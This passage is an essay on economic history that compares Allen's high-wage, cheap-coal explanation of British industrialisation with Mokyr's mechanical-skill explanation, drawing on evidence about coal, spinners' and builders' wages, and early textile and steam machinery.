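The reverberatory furnace was especially important. It kept the coal apart from the material being worked and heated the material with hot gases. Brass makers used it first, followed by makers of glass and pottery. In 1740 the clockmaker Benjamin Huntsman invented crucible steel, melting it in clay pots over coke. Cort later used a reverberatory furnace for puddling. John Harris, a historian of technology whom Kelly and colleagues cite, describes the switch from charcoal to coke in iron smelting as perhaps "virtually the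 last" big conversion from wood to coal.

Coal varies widely in its chemistry and ash content, and furnace men had to learn to keep a large fire at an even heat for days with the kind they had. Most of this knowledge was tacit. Huntsman's competitors in Sheffield soon copied his steel, but French manufacturers could not make it consistently, even with strong government support. Machine makers needed good steel for the files and cutting tools that workers used to shape metal parts.

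Kelly and colleagues connect these trades to the places that industrialised. Sheffield had steel, Birmingham had forges, foundries and small metal goods, and watchmaking in south Lancashire had grown up around a seam of low-sulphur coal that suited brass. Mining was also a training ground. George Stephenson and the other engineers who developed steam power after Watt started there. The West Country produced charcoal iron but had to send it to Birmingham to be worked. The region's cloth industry had few mechanics nearby and did not mechanise successfully.

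The county data support a link between coal and skill. In the 2020 study, a county twice as far from a coalfield had between 21 and 25 per cent fewer mechanics and toolmakers, after allowing for apprenticeship fees, population density or both. The study counts men in their sixties in 1851 by county of birth, and most of them would have trained in the 1790s. Some coal counties were already industrialising by then, so part of the link may reflect new factories rather than centuries of metalwork. In the published version, Kelly and colleagues conclude that nearness to coal itself explains little about where industry grew. But a comparison that holds skill constant would hide any effect coal had on industry by increasing the number of mechanics.

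Mechanical skill also developed away from the coalfields. London had no coalfield, but its watch and instrument makers served a large consumer and maritime market. Allen uses watchmaking to support his own explanation. He thinks Britain had the world's largest watch industry because high wages let more people buy watches, and that the industry then supplied the toolmakers and gear-cutters needed to build textile machinery.

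### The metal counties

Kelly and colleagues also tested what predicted employment in metalworking across 41 English counties in 1851. The predictors included distance to coal, access to markets, latitude, mechanical skill in the 1790s, and whether the county was Staffordshire, Warwickshire or Worcestershire, the old metalworking counties of the West Midlands.

| Type of work | Elasticity with distance to coal | Elasticity with mechanical skill | Employment share in the old metal counties, as a multiple of the share elsewhere |
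|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | −0.21 (0.10) | 0.15 (0.14) | 3.4 |
| Making metal | −0.60 (0.23) | 0.15 (0.35) | 6.6 |
| Metal products | −0.15 (0.09) | 0.16 (0.13) | 3.0 |
| Sheet metal | −0.10 (0.16) | 0.12 (0.24) | 2.3 |

Standard errors are in brackets, and an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. The skill measure does not improve the prediction in any row. Kelly and colleagues call nearness to coal a strong predictor for all three kinds of work, but the figures clearly support this only for making metal, which used the most fuel. A tinsmith could work some way from a coalfield because he bought his metal ready-made.

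This weakens the skill explanation, because iron was one of the leading industries of the Industrial Revolution, and counties with more mechanics did not have noticeably more of it once coal and the West Midlands were taken into account. Kelly and colleagues reply that even in 1851 metalworking relied on traditional skills in forging and smelting, which differed from the skills needed to build machines. This is plausible, and their history of furnace work supports it, but they have no separate measure of forging skill. Their marker for the West Midlands captures everything those three counties shared, which could include good ore and fireclay as well as expertise. Predicting metalworking in 1851 from a county's reputation as an old centre of metalworking is also nearly circular.

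The heat argument can also support Allen. If cheap fuel helped to create the metal trades, and those trades trained the mechanics, then a factor price was partly responsible for the skill that Mokyr treats as the binding constraint. Kelly and colleagues answer that coal was necessary for heavy metalworking but not sufficient, since many parts of Britain had coal and only a few became major centres of the trade. Newcastle had the cheapest energy in Allen's comparison but was not one of their three major centres. Even if fuel prices did build up Britain's skills over two centuries, that process differs from the one Allen describes, in which manufacturers of the 1770s bought machines to save on wages.

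### Coalfields and the growth of cities

Clark and Jacks (2007), in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869*, conclude that English coal reserves added a negligible amount to incomes during the Industrial Revolution. They estimate that if Europe had had no coal, Britain could have imported Baltic timber with the same heat content for an extra expense of no more than 4 per cent of national income, even in the 1860s. The blog post *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* objects that their finding of no productivity growth in coal mining is irrelevant to whether coal mattered. The timber estimate is more relevant, but it counts only the fuel bill. If Kelly and colleagues are right about where mechanics came from, a Britain without coal would also have had fewer mechanics.

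Fernihough and O'Rourke (2014), in *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, tested coal's importance by comparing the population growth of 2,147 European cities between 1300 and 1900 with their distance from the nearest of 124 major coalfields. If the new coal-using technologies mattered, cities near coal should have started to grow faster than those farther away only after the technologies arrived. They accounted for differences between countries in each period, terrain, farming conditions and distance to the sea.

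People might have opened mines near cities that were already growing, which would make coal look more important than it was. Fernihough and O'Rourke therefore repeated the test using distance to Carboniferous rock, which often contains coal and formed long before cities existed. The result held. In the version published in 2021, they report no relationship between coalfields and city growth before 1750, and substantially faster growth near coalfields afterwards.

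In the 2014 paper, Fernihough and O'Rourke also attribute about 60 per cent of European city growth between 1750 and 1900 to coal-using technologies, but this estimate is much less secure. They calculate it by subtracting a coal effect from each city's population in 1900. Because of the way they scale distance, that effect falls to zero only at 10,000 kilometres from a coalfield, farther than any city in Europe. For a city 50 kilometres from coal, moving the zero point to 1,000 kilometres would reduce the effect on the logarithm of population by 43 per cent. They also do not account for the possibility that people who moved to coalfield cities would otherwise have moved to other cities.

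City sizes can't show whether coal mattered for power, for heat or for the skills it fostered, and Fernihough and O'Rourke take no position on what drove invention. But the timing fits the spread of steam, which provided 35,000 of Britain's 170,000 horsepower in 1800 and 2.06 million of its 2.3 million in 1870. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, Allen cites Crafts's estimate that steam accounted for two-fifths of the growth in British labour productivity between 1850 and 1870. Coal power was therefore very important to later growth, though it contributed little to the early cotton industry.

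The city evidence also conflicts with Allen's claim that the price of coal became irrelevant to the commercial use of steam engines once they burned only 3 pounds per horsepower-hour. When Fernihough and O'Rourke leave out the United Kingdom, their simplest estimates show coalfield cities pulling ahead of others only after 1850, when engines were already efficient. A likely reason is that manufacturers installed so many more engines, and ironmasters burned so much more coke, that being near a coalfield still saved a lot of money. By mid-century, steam engines were in use in all the coalfields of northern France, Belgium and western Germany. Until around 1890, it was cheaper to carry iron ore from Lorraine to the coal of the Ruhr than to carry coke to the ore.

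## Was British labour really expensive?

Allen's critics have disputed his wage figures much more than his coal prices. His explanation requires British labour to have been expensive for employers who were considering buying machines. High wage figures don't establish this, because workers may not have received those wages, or may have produced more in return for them.

### What Allen's wage series measure

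Economic historians usually take building labourers as representative of unskilled men, as Allen does in *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution* (2013). To compare cities with different currencies and food, he calculates a welfare ratio, which is a labourer's yearly earnings divided by the yearly cost of keeping a family at subsistence. At a ratio of 1, the family could just get by. Allen assumes that the man worked 250 days a year, excludes his wife's and children's earnings, and prices a basket of goods based on the cheapest grain in each place.

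Allen at first allowed 1,940 calories a day for a man and three times a man's basket for a family of four. Jane Humphries objected that this was too little food, and he agreed. He now allows 2,100 calories a day for each family member. This made subsistence more expensive everywhere, so it hardly changed how the cities compared.

Between 1700 and 1760, the ratio was about 3 in London, 2 in the rest of southern England, 1.5 in northern England and 1 in northern Italy. Hargreaves built the jenny in Lancashire, where wages were much lower than in London, though London's figure gets the most attention.

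Allen illustrates what he means by high wages with a gardener at Ealing, near London, whose household budget Sir Frederick Eden published in the 1790s. The family had about £38 12s a year and spent much of it on white bread, meat, cheese, beer and sugar. The gardener complained that times were hard. By Allen's calculation, the family could have got the same calories from oatmeal and saved nearly £18, a choice that labourers in Italy or India did not have.

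A welfare ratio measures living standards, but the incentive to buy a machine depends on the wage relative to the machine's price. An employer paid the same wage whatever the worker's family ate, so some disputes about Allen's figures matter less for his theory than they first appear to. López Losa and Piquero Zarauz, for example, priced wheat bread in both London and Madrid and found a much smaller English advantage than Allen did using oats for England. Allen replies that oats were the cheap grain of northern Europe and that Spain was too dry to grow them. The choice of grain affects estimates of how well off Spanish workers were, but not whether a jenny was worth its price in Lancashire.

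### What a hand spinner earned

The first spinning machines mostly replaced women, so their pay is a better test than a builder's. Allen thinks they shared in the high-wage economy. In his series, a woman spinning full time earned about a third of a northern building labourer's wage around 1600 and about two-thirds by 1750. He attributes the rise to the growth of the wool industry, which by his estimate needed the equivalent of 18 per cent of adult women as spinners in 1500 and 62 per cent in 1770.

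He uses this rise to explain why the machines were invented when they were. A jenny would have returned less than 3 per cent a year at seventeenth-century wages, but about 33 per cent by the middle of the eighteenth century. The series peaked at 12d a day around 1770, close to the date of the inventions.

Allen took his figures from two other historians, Craig Muldrew and Charles Feinstein, who had relied mainly on what writers of the time said spinners earned. They include only six estimates for the years from 1588 to 1750. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, instead collected more than 2,500 observations from the late sixteenth century to the early nineteenth. Many came from the account books of spinning schools and of merchants who supplied women with fibre and paid them for the yarn. Most spinners produced less than half a pound of yarn a day. Pseudoerasmus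 puts their typical earnings in this dataset at about 4d a day, compared with the 8d or more that Allen assumed.

Humphries and Schneider later added 1,726 observations from 16 more sources and ran a regression on 4,283 daily wages. For the same kind of worker, fibre and year, wages in account books were about 37 per cent lower than those reported by social commentators. The commentators even reported higher wages for children than account books recorded for women spinning wool. Nominal wages rose by roughly 0.2 per cent a year over the whole period, or about a fifth in a century, with no surge before the machines arrived.

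About half of these daily wages are estimates. Where the records gave only a payment per pound spun, Humphries and Schneider multiplied it by an estimate of how much a woman could spin in a day. These estimated wages were about 10 per cent lower than the others, which is too small a difference to explain the gap between 4d and 8d.

### Were these women working full days?

In *Spinning their Wheels* (2018), Allen replied that daily earnings are a poor guide to the wage unless we know how many hours the women worked. The figures for the 1750s range from 0.2d to 16d a day, and he thinks differences in working time must explain much of that range. His own figure of 8d was for a "sturdy, hardworking" young woman who spun a pound of yarn in a full day. He assumed that the typical spinner worked 40 per cent of full time and so earned 3.2d, which is close to what Humphries and Schneider found after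 1730, so on this view their evidence supports his model.

He also argued that the sample was full of unproductive workers. Girls at spinning schools were still learning to spin, and parishes gave work to women who couldn't support themselves. Those in the charity schemes spun one to three pounds a week, while workers at the sample's only commercial business, at Newbury around 1630, spun more than ten.

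Humphries and Schneider replied that poor women and children were a normal part of the spinning workforce, and that charity schemes often supplied commercial manufacturers. The Newbury business had begun as a charity. It spun poor wool and paid only 1¾d to 2d per pound spun, so even at that speed a spinner working six days a week earned about 3d to 3½d a day. The weight of yarn spun is a bad measure of a spinner's ability when yarn quality varies this much.

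For cotton, Allen relied on Richard Guest's 1823 history of the industry, which put the cost of spinning a pound of coarse weft in 1760 at 9d. Guest didn't say how long the work took. Allen divided 9d by 8.275d, the average daily pay of women hired by the year as servants, and got 1.09 days, close to his figure of a pound a day. This calculation assumes that spinners earned as much as servants, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

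Humphries and Schneider used other details in the same passage. Guest's weaver needed three adults to supply him with 12 pounds of weft over 14 days. If half of their work was spinning, each full-time spinner produced about 0.57 pounds a day. At 9d a pound, she earned about 5d a day, well below Allen's figure but above the 4d that spinners typically earned.

Both sides also looked to America, but the evidence that someone could spin a pound of cotton a day by hand is weak. Allen cited an official survey of 1899 that implies 1.15 days of hand spinning for each pound, but the investigators didn't identify their informants, and few people alive by then could have spun cotton by hand for a living. Thomas Jefferson's records suggest that enslaved women who worked from dawn to dusk spun about half a pound a day. He probably timed them for a short stretch and multiplied by the hours of daylight,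 so even half a pound may be more than they could have kept up.

Allen also dropped his 12d peak in the 2018 reply, saying only that he had excluded the figure. Humphries and Schneider think it came from a single remark by Arthur Young in 1771. Without it, Allen's own series is flat from 1750 to 1779, so rising wages can't explain why the spinning inventions came in the 1760s and 1770s.

### What a pound of yarn cost

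Working hours matter much less for the merchant's costs, because he paid by the pound. A woman who spun a pound a day for 8d cost him the same per pound as one who spun half a pound for 4d. So low daily earnings don't prove that yarn was cheap to spin, and Allen can't show that it was expensive by converting those earnings to a full-time wage.

Humphries and Schneider examined 2,187 piece rates, the payments per pound of yarn. After allowing for the source, the worker and the fibre, they found no significant trend over time. The rate was lower in the 1760s than in the 1750s. Their regression puts it about 4½d a pound higher in the 1770s than in the 1760s, but Hargreaves had built his jenny and Arkwright had patented his water frame by 1769. The increase therefore came too late to have prompted either invention, though it may have encouraged people to buy the machines.

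Most of this evidence comes from wool, and few of the observations are from Lancashire. Pseudoerasmus points out that Allen's argument could therefore still hold. If women could not easily move between districts, growing demand for cotton yarn could have raised spinners' pay in Lancashire while the national average stayed flat. Allen can't easily use this defence, because he built his own series on the assumption that the wool industry set the wages of cotton spinners.

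Spinning could also have become more expensive without any rise in pay. *Wages at the Wheel* (Humphries and Schneider, 2019) describes a Suffolk firm whose network of spinners covered 60 miles. The county's yarn masters met every year to agree on piece rates, which helped them hold pay down as they took on more women. But somebody had to carry fibre to each household and collect the yarn, and Pseudoerasmus argues that the cost of doing this rose quickly as a network spread. A machine that produced more yarn in one place would have saved money even if every spinner was badly paid.

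In Allen's calculation the spinner herself buys the jenny, and her daily earnings do affect her return. If a full day's spinning was worth 4d rather than 6.25d, and the rest of his central case is unchanged, her return falls from 38 to about 17 per cent, barely above the 15 per cent he thinks a buyer would have required.

Humphries and Schneider prefer to explain the spinning jenny by cheap labour, because it suited children better than adults and so let a poorly paid child do a woman's work. Allen answers that low wages discourage mechanisation because they leave employers less to save. He is right about a machine that only replaces some of a woman's hours. But if a child replaces her, the employer saves the difference between their wages, and even that saving is larger where women are better paid.

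### What London builders took home

The London figures in Allen's international comparisons come from Elizabeth Gilboy, Leonard Schwarz and Jeremy Boulton, who copied daily rates from the records of institutions such as Westminster Abbey and Greenwich Hospital. In *Real contracts and mistaken wages* (2016), the economic historian Judy Stephenson examined how these institutions organised building work and found that most of the records were contractors' bills. In December 1700, for example, the mason Edward Strong charged Greenwich Hospital 2s 6d a day for some of his men and 20d for others. Historians had treated such charges as wages, but the contractors paid their men less than they charged.

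The difference covered several costs. Clients at Westminster and Greenwich typically paid 15 to 30 months after the work was done, and Stephenson estimates that a delay of 18 months cost the contractor at least 10 per cent of his bill. Greenwich also knocked an average of 15 per cent off Strong's bills for day work. Strong also had to pay for supervisors and premises, and he expected a profit. Stephenson concludes that actual pay was 20 to 30 per cent below the existing series. This would put London wages below Amsterdam's, and only a little above those in the rest of north-west Europe until 1780.

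The gap may be larger for the least skilled men. Stephenson (2018) argues in *The Pay of Labourers and Unskilled Men on London Building Sites, 1650–1770* that the "labourers" in the series were semi-skilled, and that unskilled men often earned little more than half the accepted figure.

Allen accepts a much smaller correction, if any. Stephenson's direct evidence of pay comes from one contractor's books, and Allen notes that his own figure for craftsmen matches the higher of the two most common rates in them. The lower rate was 15 per cent less. Averaging the two would reduce Allen's figure for craftsmen's wages by about 8 per cent, and similar reasoning would reduce his figure for labourers' wages by 17 per cent. Allen adds that most builders worked at piece rates and so probably earned more than the day rate. Pseudoerasmus calls the piece-rate argument special pleading, because the wage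 series for other cities also use day rates.

Even after Stephenson's correction, a labourer in London earned at least 40 per cent more in real terms than one in Paris. On Allen's figures, the Paris labourer's real wage was about 50 per cent of the Londoner's between 1750 and 1775. Reducing the London wage by 20 per cent raises that share to about 62 per cent, and reducing it by 30 per cent raises it to about 71 per cent.

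The correction also affects workers' incomes more than employers' costs. Greenwich Hospital paid the contractor's price for a mason's day, less any deduction, regardless of what the mason received. A manufacturer who hired workers directly would have avoided the contractor's profit, but he still had to supervise them and pay them before his customers paid him. A day's labour probably cost him something between the wage and the contractor's price.

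Stephenson's findings are also about London. Donald Woodward, whose work she cites, found that in northern towns small masters with a few journeymen and apprentices still did the building work up to 1750, so there is less reason to think that wage records from the industrial north include a large contractor's margin.

### Expensive workers or productive ones?

Even an accurate wage may be a bad measure of what labour cost. In *Precocious Albion*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2014) argue that British workers around 1750 were much stronger and more skilled than workers on the Continent. If so, their unit labour cost, the wage divided by what they produced, may have been no higher than on the Continent. Arthur Young made the same point in the eighteenth century, writing that labour is generally "in reality the cheapest where it is nominally the dearest".

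Kelly and colleagues base part of their case on food and height. In an early draft of the paper, they cite estimates that, beyond what the body needed to stay alive, the average diet supplied 858 calories a day for work in Britain in 1800, 43 per cent more than the 600 in France in 1785. Englishmen were also about 4 centimetres taller than Frenchmen. From modern studies of height and pay in poorer countries, Kelly and colleagues infer that this height difference could account for a wage gap of 20 to 30 per cent. That inference is uncertain, because modern employers may pay tall people more for reasons that have little to do with strength.

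Harvest work provides a more direct comparison. Around 1800, reaping a hectare of wheat took one man about 7.2 days in England and 12.9 in France, so an English reaper did about 79 per cent more in a day. A French reaper paid 10d a day would have cost 129d a hectare. An English reaper paid 15d a day would have cost 108d, making English labour cheaper despite the higher wage. At 20d a day he would have cost 144d, making it more expensive.

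The harvest figures probably exaggerate the difference between the workers, because soil and equipment also varied. In the Nord, on the Belgian border, reaping took only 9.3 days a hectare, so the English advantage over that region was about 29 per cent. Strength also mattered much more in reaping than in spinning, and Humphries and Schneider found no evidence that English spinners were unusually fast.

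### When productive workers make a machine worth buying

Equal unit labour costs would not always remove the British incentive to mechanise. Suppose an English worker earns 15d a day and makes 15 pieces by hand, while a French worker earns 10d and makes 10. Each piece costs 1d in wages in both countries. The table shows how much each of two machines would save per day, before paying for the machine. The first triples its operator's output by hand. The second makes 30 pieces a day regardless of who operates it.

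| | Daily wage | Pieces a day by hand | Wage cost per piece | Saved by the machine that triples output | Saved by the machine that makes 30 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 10d | 10 | 1d | 20d | 20d |
| England, workers 50% more productive | 15d | 15 | 1d | 30d | 15d |
| England, workers 20% more productive | 15d | 12 | 1.25d | 30d | 22.5d |

With the first machine, the better English worker makes 45 pieces for 15d. Those pieces would have cost 45d by hand, so the machine saves 30d a day, compared with 20d in France. If it costs 25d a day to own, it is profitable in England but not in France, even though unit labour costs are the same, because the faster worker makes more pieces with it each day.

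With the second machine, the result is reversed and the French owner saves more. Thirty pieces cost 30d by hand in either country, but the English operator is paid more. The machine becomes a better investment in England than in France only if English workers are less productive than their wages imply, as in the last row.

A spinner turned the jenny by hand and controlled its pace, so it resembled the first machine. The objection about unit labour cost is therefore weaker against Allen's account of the jenny than it might seem. Arkwright's water frame was closer to the second kind because a water wheel set its pace, and Allen's account of it does require English hand spinning to have cost more per pound of yarn.

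Few machines were purely of the second kind, however. In 1841 the engineer Grenville Withers told a parliamentary inquiry that he had installed self-acting mules, which were automatic spinning machines, at Verviers in Belgium exactly as in Manchester, yet they produced only two-thirds as much. Manchester's workers had decades more experience with such machines by then, so his testimony is weak evidence about 1770. But it shows that even automatic machinery could produce more with better workers.

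On this reasoning, high wages could have accompanied early mechanisation without causing it. Kelly and colleagues see high wages mainly as a result of good food, health and training, which made people more productive with or without machines. Good pay also bought better food, so cause and effect probably ran in both directions.

### How much of the wage gap is left

Allen's best evidence that the English were well paid comes from diet and height rather than wage records. Estimates from the time put wheat's share of the bread eaten in England at 20 per cent in 1688 and 62.5 per cent in 1764. One recent study puts the average height of working-class Englishmen in the eighteenth century at 172 centimetres, while French soldiers in the 1780s and 1790s averaged under 164. An older study puts the English at 165 to 167, which is still above the French figure. The gap between the two English estimates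 depends partly on whether the Royal Marines are included.

The same evidence makes it harder to say that English labour was expensive. Kelly and colleagues use height and diet to argue that English workers produced more. Well-fed English workers were better paid than French workers, but their employers probably got more work out of them, so the evidence on height and diet doesn't favour either side.

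The comparison between English and French spinners rests on wages that Young recorded on his travels, which imply that an English spinner could buy about a third more than a French one. Humphries and Schneider found that the wages reported by commentators like Young were too high. If he overstated pay equally in both countries, the gap remains, but the jenny becomes less profitable in each. Humphries and Schneider say that Allen would need records of actual payments to French spinners to defend his comparison. Their own dataset covers only Britain.

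British workers therefore probably earned more than French ones, though by less than Allen first thought, and his claim that jennies were worth more in England may still be right. The evidence is much weaker for his explanation of the timing, which is that rising pay for spinners led someone to invent a spinning machine. Neither the spinners' daily earnings nor the piece rates in the account books show that rise before the 1760s.

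## What did skilled mechanics do that a design could not?

Mokyr's explanation concerns how an idea for a machine gets built. A drawing can give the number of teeth on a gear, but somebody still has to cut the teeth so that they mesh, work out why the machine jams, and replace the gear when it wears down. Where nobody could do that work, the idea did not become a working machine, whatever British spinners earned.

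*The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution* (Meisenzahl and Mokyr, 2011) calls this ability competence and divides the people behind new technology into inventors, tweakers and implementers. Inventors had the main idea. Tweakers fixed its faults, improved it and adapted it to new uses. Implementers built, installed, ran and repaired the machines, and filled in whatever the instructions left out. Many people did more than one of these jobs, and the line between tweaking and implementing is blurry.

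The argument is that inventors who lacked skilled workmen produced curiosities, as Leonardo da Vinci did, and that the workmen would eventually have run out of things to improve without new ideas from inventors.

### The water frame

Roller spinning was about thirty years old when Arkwright took it up. Edward Baines wrote in 1835 that John Wyatt had described the method "with the utmost distinctness" in a 1738 patent specification (*Edward Baines on the Mechanization of Spinning*, 2017). Wyatt's partner Lewis Paul took out the patent, and their machines spun cotton for some years.

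A loose strand of cotton passed between one pair of rollers and then between a second, faster pair, which drew it out thinner before a spindle twisted it. Good cotton fibres were about an inch long, according to *Richard Arkwright Cotton King*, and the two pairs had to be farther apart than that, because a fibre that both pairs gripped at once would snap.

Arkwright, who had trained as a wigmaker, met John Kay, a Warrington clockmaker, in 1767. Grace's Guide, an online encyclopedia of British industrial history, records that six months later Kay agreed to turn some brass for him. They then discussed rollers, and Kay made a small model. They asked Peter Atherton, a Warrington instrument maker, to build the full machine. Atherton refused, but he lent them a smith and watch-tool maker for the heavier parts, and Kay made the clockwork.

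The gearing of a spinning machine was usually called clockwork. Insurers valued the contents of a mill under two headings, "millwright's work" for the power supply and "clockmaker's work" for the machinery. Kelly and colleagues report that at one mill in 1799, the clockmaker's work was valued at £950 and the millwright's at £350. Rollers and spindles had to be accurate, which depended on the maker's skill until machine tools could cut identical parts. The Manchester cotton spinner John Kennedy recalled that Arkwright's machine created a demand for "a higher class of mechanics", such as watchmakers and instrument makers. Brass gears wore out quickly, so iron founders and makers of large clocks took over the work and made the gears in cast iron.

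Arkwright needed a clockmaker, but a shortage of clockmakers may not have been what held roller spinning back. Thomas Highs, who may have invented the frame, had employed Kay earlier but lacked the money to patent or develop the idea. Wyatt and Paul also worked in England, without Arkwright's success. Allen would count the cost of Kay's work and the borrowed smith's as a development cost, which Arkwright was willing to pay because he expected a market. The case supports Mokyr only if someone like Arkwright would have struggled to find a clockmaker like Kay in France.

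### Watt's cylinder

Newcomen's engine could work with a rough cylinder because a layer of water on top of the piston sealed the gap around it. Watt wanted to keep his cylinder hot, so he could not use water. Steam therefore escaped wherever the piston fitted badly. He thought of the separate condenser in 1765 and built an experimental engine in Scotland in 1768, but its cylinder was flimsy and fitted poorly. He told his partner, John Roebuck, that the main obstacle to building engines was always "smith-work".

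Roebuck gave Watt money and access to the Carron ironworks, but Watt still spent about five years failing to get pistons and cylinders made precisely enough, according to Momentous Britain's *James Watt*. Roebuck went bankrupt, the Birmingham manufacturer Matthew Boulton acquired his share in the patent, and in 1774 Watt moved to Boulton's metalworks. Boulton promised him workmen as far ahead of ordinary ones in accuracy as an instrument maker was of a blacksmith.

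The ironmaster John Wilkinson solved the problem of boring an accurate cylinder. In 1774 he patented a more accurate way of boring cannon, turning the casting instead of the boring bar, and in about 1775 he built a machine for boring cylinders. Watt could then promise that a cylinder 72 inches across would be off by no more than the thickness of a thin sixpence at its worst point.

The engine was still hard to build. Watt complained of "villainous bad workmanship" even in Birmingham, and poor castings were the most common reason his early engines performed disappointingly. The valve gear was the most intricate part, but it gave Watt little trouble because he had trained as an instrument maker and could hire watchmakers. Boilers remained a weakness until the mid-nineteenth century. Their makers riveted them together from small iron plates, and owners often plugged the leaks with oatmeal or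 dung.

Watt's employees also improved the engine. One of them, John Southern, invented the indicator diagram, a curve from which an engineer could calculate how much work an engine did in each cycle.

Watt's steam engine is better evidence for the skill explanation than the water frame is. Watt had a patent, a backer and an ironworks, but he could not get a usable cylinder until he found people who could make one. Wilkinson had developed his boring method for guns, so the demand for it was military and had little to do with employers trying to save on wages. Money was a problem too, since Watt's backer was heading for bankruptcy. Watt also moved only within Britain, so his difficulties show that skill was unevenly spread there but don't show that France had less of it.

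### The jenny and the machines that replaced it

Kay's gears were beyond a village carpenter, but Allen calls the jenny "not rocket science", and Kelly and colleagues agree that any moderately competent local carpenter could have put one together. French workmen were able to copy it, so the skill explanation fails for this machine.

Kelly and colleagues reply that the jenny was an exception, and that almost every later advance needed machinery that was unusually complicated for its time. Crompton had to make the spindles, rollers and moving carriage of his mule work together, which took at least six years of experiments. He was self-taught in mechanics, and his first machine was small and wooden. Henry Stones, a mechanic from Horwich in Lancashire, turned it into a larger iron one.

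The jenny was also widely used for only a short time. In *After the great inventions*, Maw, Solar and colleagues (2022) collected 1,465 newspaper advertisements for cotton-spinning machinery in Britain and Ireland between 1780 and 1835. Jennies appeared in about 80 per cent of them in the early 1780s but in only a fifth by the end of the century, and mules overtook them in about 1795. The advertisements leave out small jennies used at home, which were too cheap to advertise.

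Mokyr's own earlier work weakens this reply a little. He and Meisenzahl wrote in 2011 that textile machinery needed "different but not necessarily sophisticated mechanical skills", and that education of any kind mattered less in textiles than in other industries. Edmund Cartwright, who invented a power loom, had trained as a clergyman. Both positions can hold if inventors of textile machines needed no training themselves because they could hire trained people, as Arkwright did. But Mokyr and Meisenzahl also attribute success in textiles partly to luck and perseverance, which are hard to count as a British advantage.

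### What came after the great inventions

Maw and colleagues also estimated how much yarn one worker could spin in a day, measured in hanks of 840 yards. They counted child helpers as workers and left out the people who prepared the cotton.

| Machine | Yarn count | Hanks per worker per day | Multiple of the hand wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand wheel, 1760s | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| Jenny, 1770s | 16 | 26 | 3.2 |
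| Hand mule, 1770s | 40 | 40 | 5 |
| Water frame, 1770s | 24 | 51 | 6.4 |
| Jenny, 1790s | 16 | 74 | 9.3 |
| Water frame, 1790s | 24 | 92 | 11.5 |
| Hand mule, 1790s | 40 | 141 | 17.6 |
| Throstle, early 1830s | 24 | 761 | 95 |
| Power-assisted mule, early 1830s | 40 | 828 | 103 |

The original spinning machines multiplied output per worker by three to six, and later improvements multiplied it by another 15 to 20. The early gains were small because a machine spindle produced at most two hanks a day, while a hand-wheel spindle produced eight. Threads kept breaking, and the spinner had to stop to repair them. In 1772 Arkwright expected each worker in his mill to produce a thousand hanks a day soon, but spinners were still short of that sixty years later.

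Between the 1790s and the early 1830s, output per worker on the mule rose almost sixfold. The average mule had 76 per cent more spindles, each worker looked after 39 per cent more mules, and each spindle produced 140 per cent more yarn, mainly because the machines ran faster.

The throstle was an improved water frame, and historians can't credit it to any one inventor. Arkwright's frame had a separate set of drums and pulleys for every four or six spindles. Over some years, several people simplified this heavy gearing until a single tin cylinder under the machine drove all the spindles. The lighter mechanism used less power, ran faster and could turn about 50% more spindles.

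These estimates rest on fragmentary sources, and the yarns differ in fineness, but a cruder measure gives a similar result. If preparation is included, a full-time worker produced about 94 pounds of yarn a year by hand, 187 with an early jenny and 2,919 in the factories of 1850.

The size of the later gains explains why Mokyr gives tweakers so much credit, but it does not show that Britain had an unusual number of them. As Maw and colleagues say, the advertisements contain little evidence about who designed or improved the machines, and part of the gain came from applying power to the mule. Paul David's version of the price argument also relies on large gains from gradual improvement, so Allen could accept every figure in the table.

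### Who the mechanics were

Meisenzahl and Mokyr used biographical dictionaries and industry histories to assemble a sample of 759 mechanics and engineers born between about 1660 and 1830. Each had made a recorded invention or improvement, usually a small one, but most had spent their careers applying existing techniques. All were men except Eleanor Coade, who invented a process for making artificial stone. The table gives the five largest fields, counting people who worked in two fields as half in each.

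| Field | People | Served an apprenticeship | No recorded training | Never took out a patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textiles | 193 | 17% | 80% | 19% |
| General engineering | 148 | 46% | 30% | 39% |
| Instruments | 90.5 | 49% | 24% | 65% |
| Roads, railways and canals | 89.5 | 61% | 22% | 56% |
| Iron and other metals | 51 | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Whole sample | 759 | 40% | 41% | 40% |

Two-thirds of the mechanics whose training the sources record had served an apprenticeship, and about a quarter had been to university. Meisenzahl and Mokyr conclude that mechanics mostly learned from other mechanics. The evidence is good for engineers and instrument makers but thin for textiles, the leading industry, where the sources give the training of only one person in five.

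About 40 per cent of the sample never took out a patent. Patents were very expensive before the reform of 1851, courts often refused to uphold them, and many engineers disapproved of them. Most people in the sample owned a business for at least part of their careers and relied on a reputation for good work or on being first to sell something better. Others kept their methods secret. Titus Salt never patented his way of working alpaca wool, and he became the richest man in Bradford. Kennedy improved fine spinning on the mule without a patent. Christine MacLeod found that few patents aimed to save labour, but her finding doesn't cover the large share of mechanics' work that was never patented.

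Meisenzahl and Mokyr admit that their sample covers only a small fraction of the people who mattered. They think these people were the most skilled 3 to 5 per cent of the labour force, slightly more than Mokyr's later figure of 2 per cent. That would be tens of thousands of people, and the vast majority left no record. An ordinary millwright who built good machines but invented nothing could not have got into the sample. There is also no matching French sample, so the biographies show how British mechanics trained and earned a living, but not whether Britain had more of them than France.

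### What a mechanic could not write down

A workman could learn some of what mechanics knew from a drawing or from the machine itself. If he examined a jenny, he could see how it worked. The historian John Harris found that methods of heating with coal, in trades such as glass and steel, were much harder to transfer abroad than machines. According to his obituary in Technology and Culture, *John R. Harris* (1998), he called what the furnacemen knew the "knacks" of the trade. A knack combined a trained hand with judgement gained from experience. Workers could hardly analyse their own knacks, so another country could acquire this skill only by attracting the workers.

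Puddling shows how far a published method could be from a usable one. Cort patented his process in 1783 and 1784, but Richard Crawshay had to experiment for years at his large ironworks in Wales. It was the early 1790s before he could make iron good and cheap enough for his customers to prefer it to the traditional product. Meisenzahl and Mokyr quote a historian who says puddlers learned the job "by doing, not by talking".

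Metalworking relied less on tacit skill as engineers built better tools. A craftsman filing a piston rod depended on his hands and eyes for accuracy. Wilkinson's boring machine built some of that accuracy into the equipment, and in the 1820s Manchester became the world centre for developing machine tools to shape iron parts. Hand skill was therefore probably most important in the early decades, when mechanics had to make machines without good machine tools.

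### French theory and French lathes

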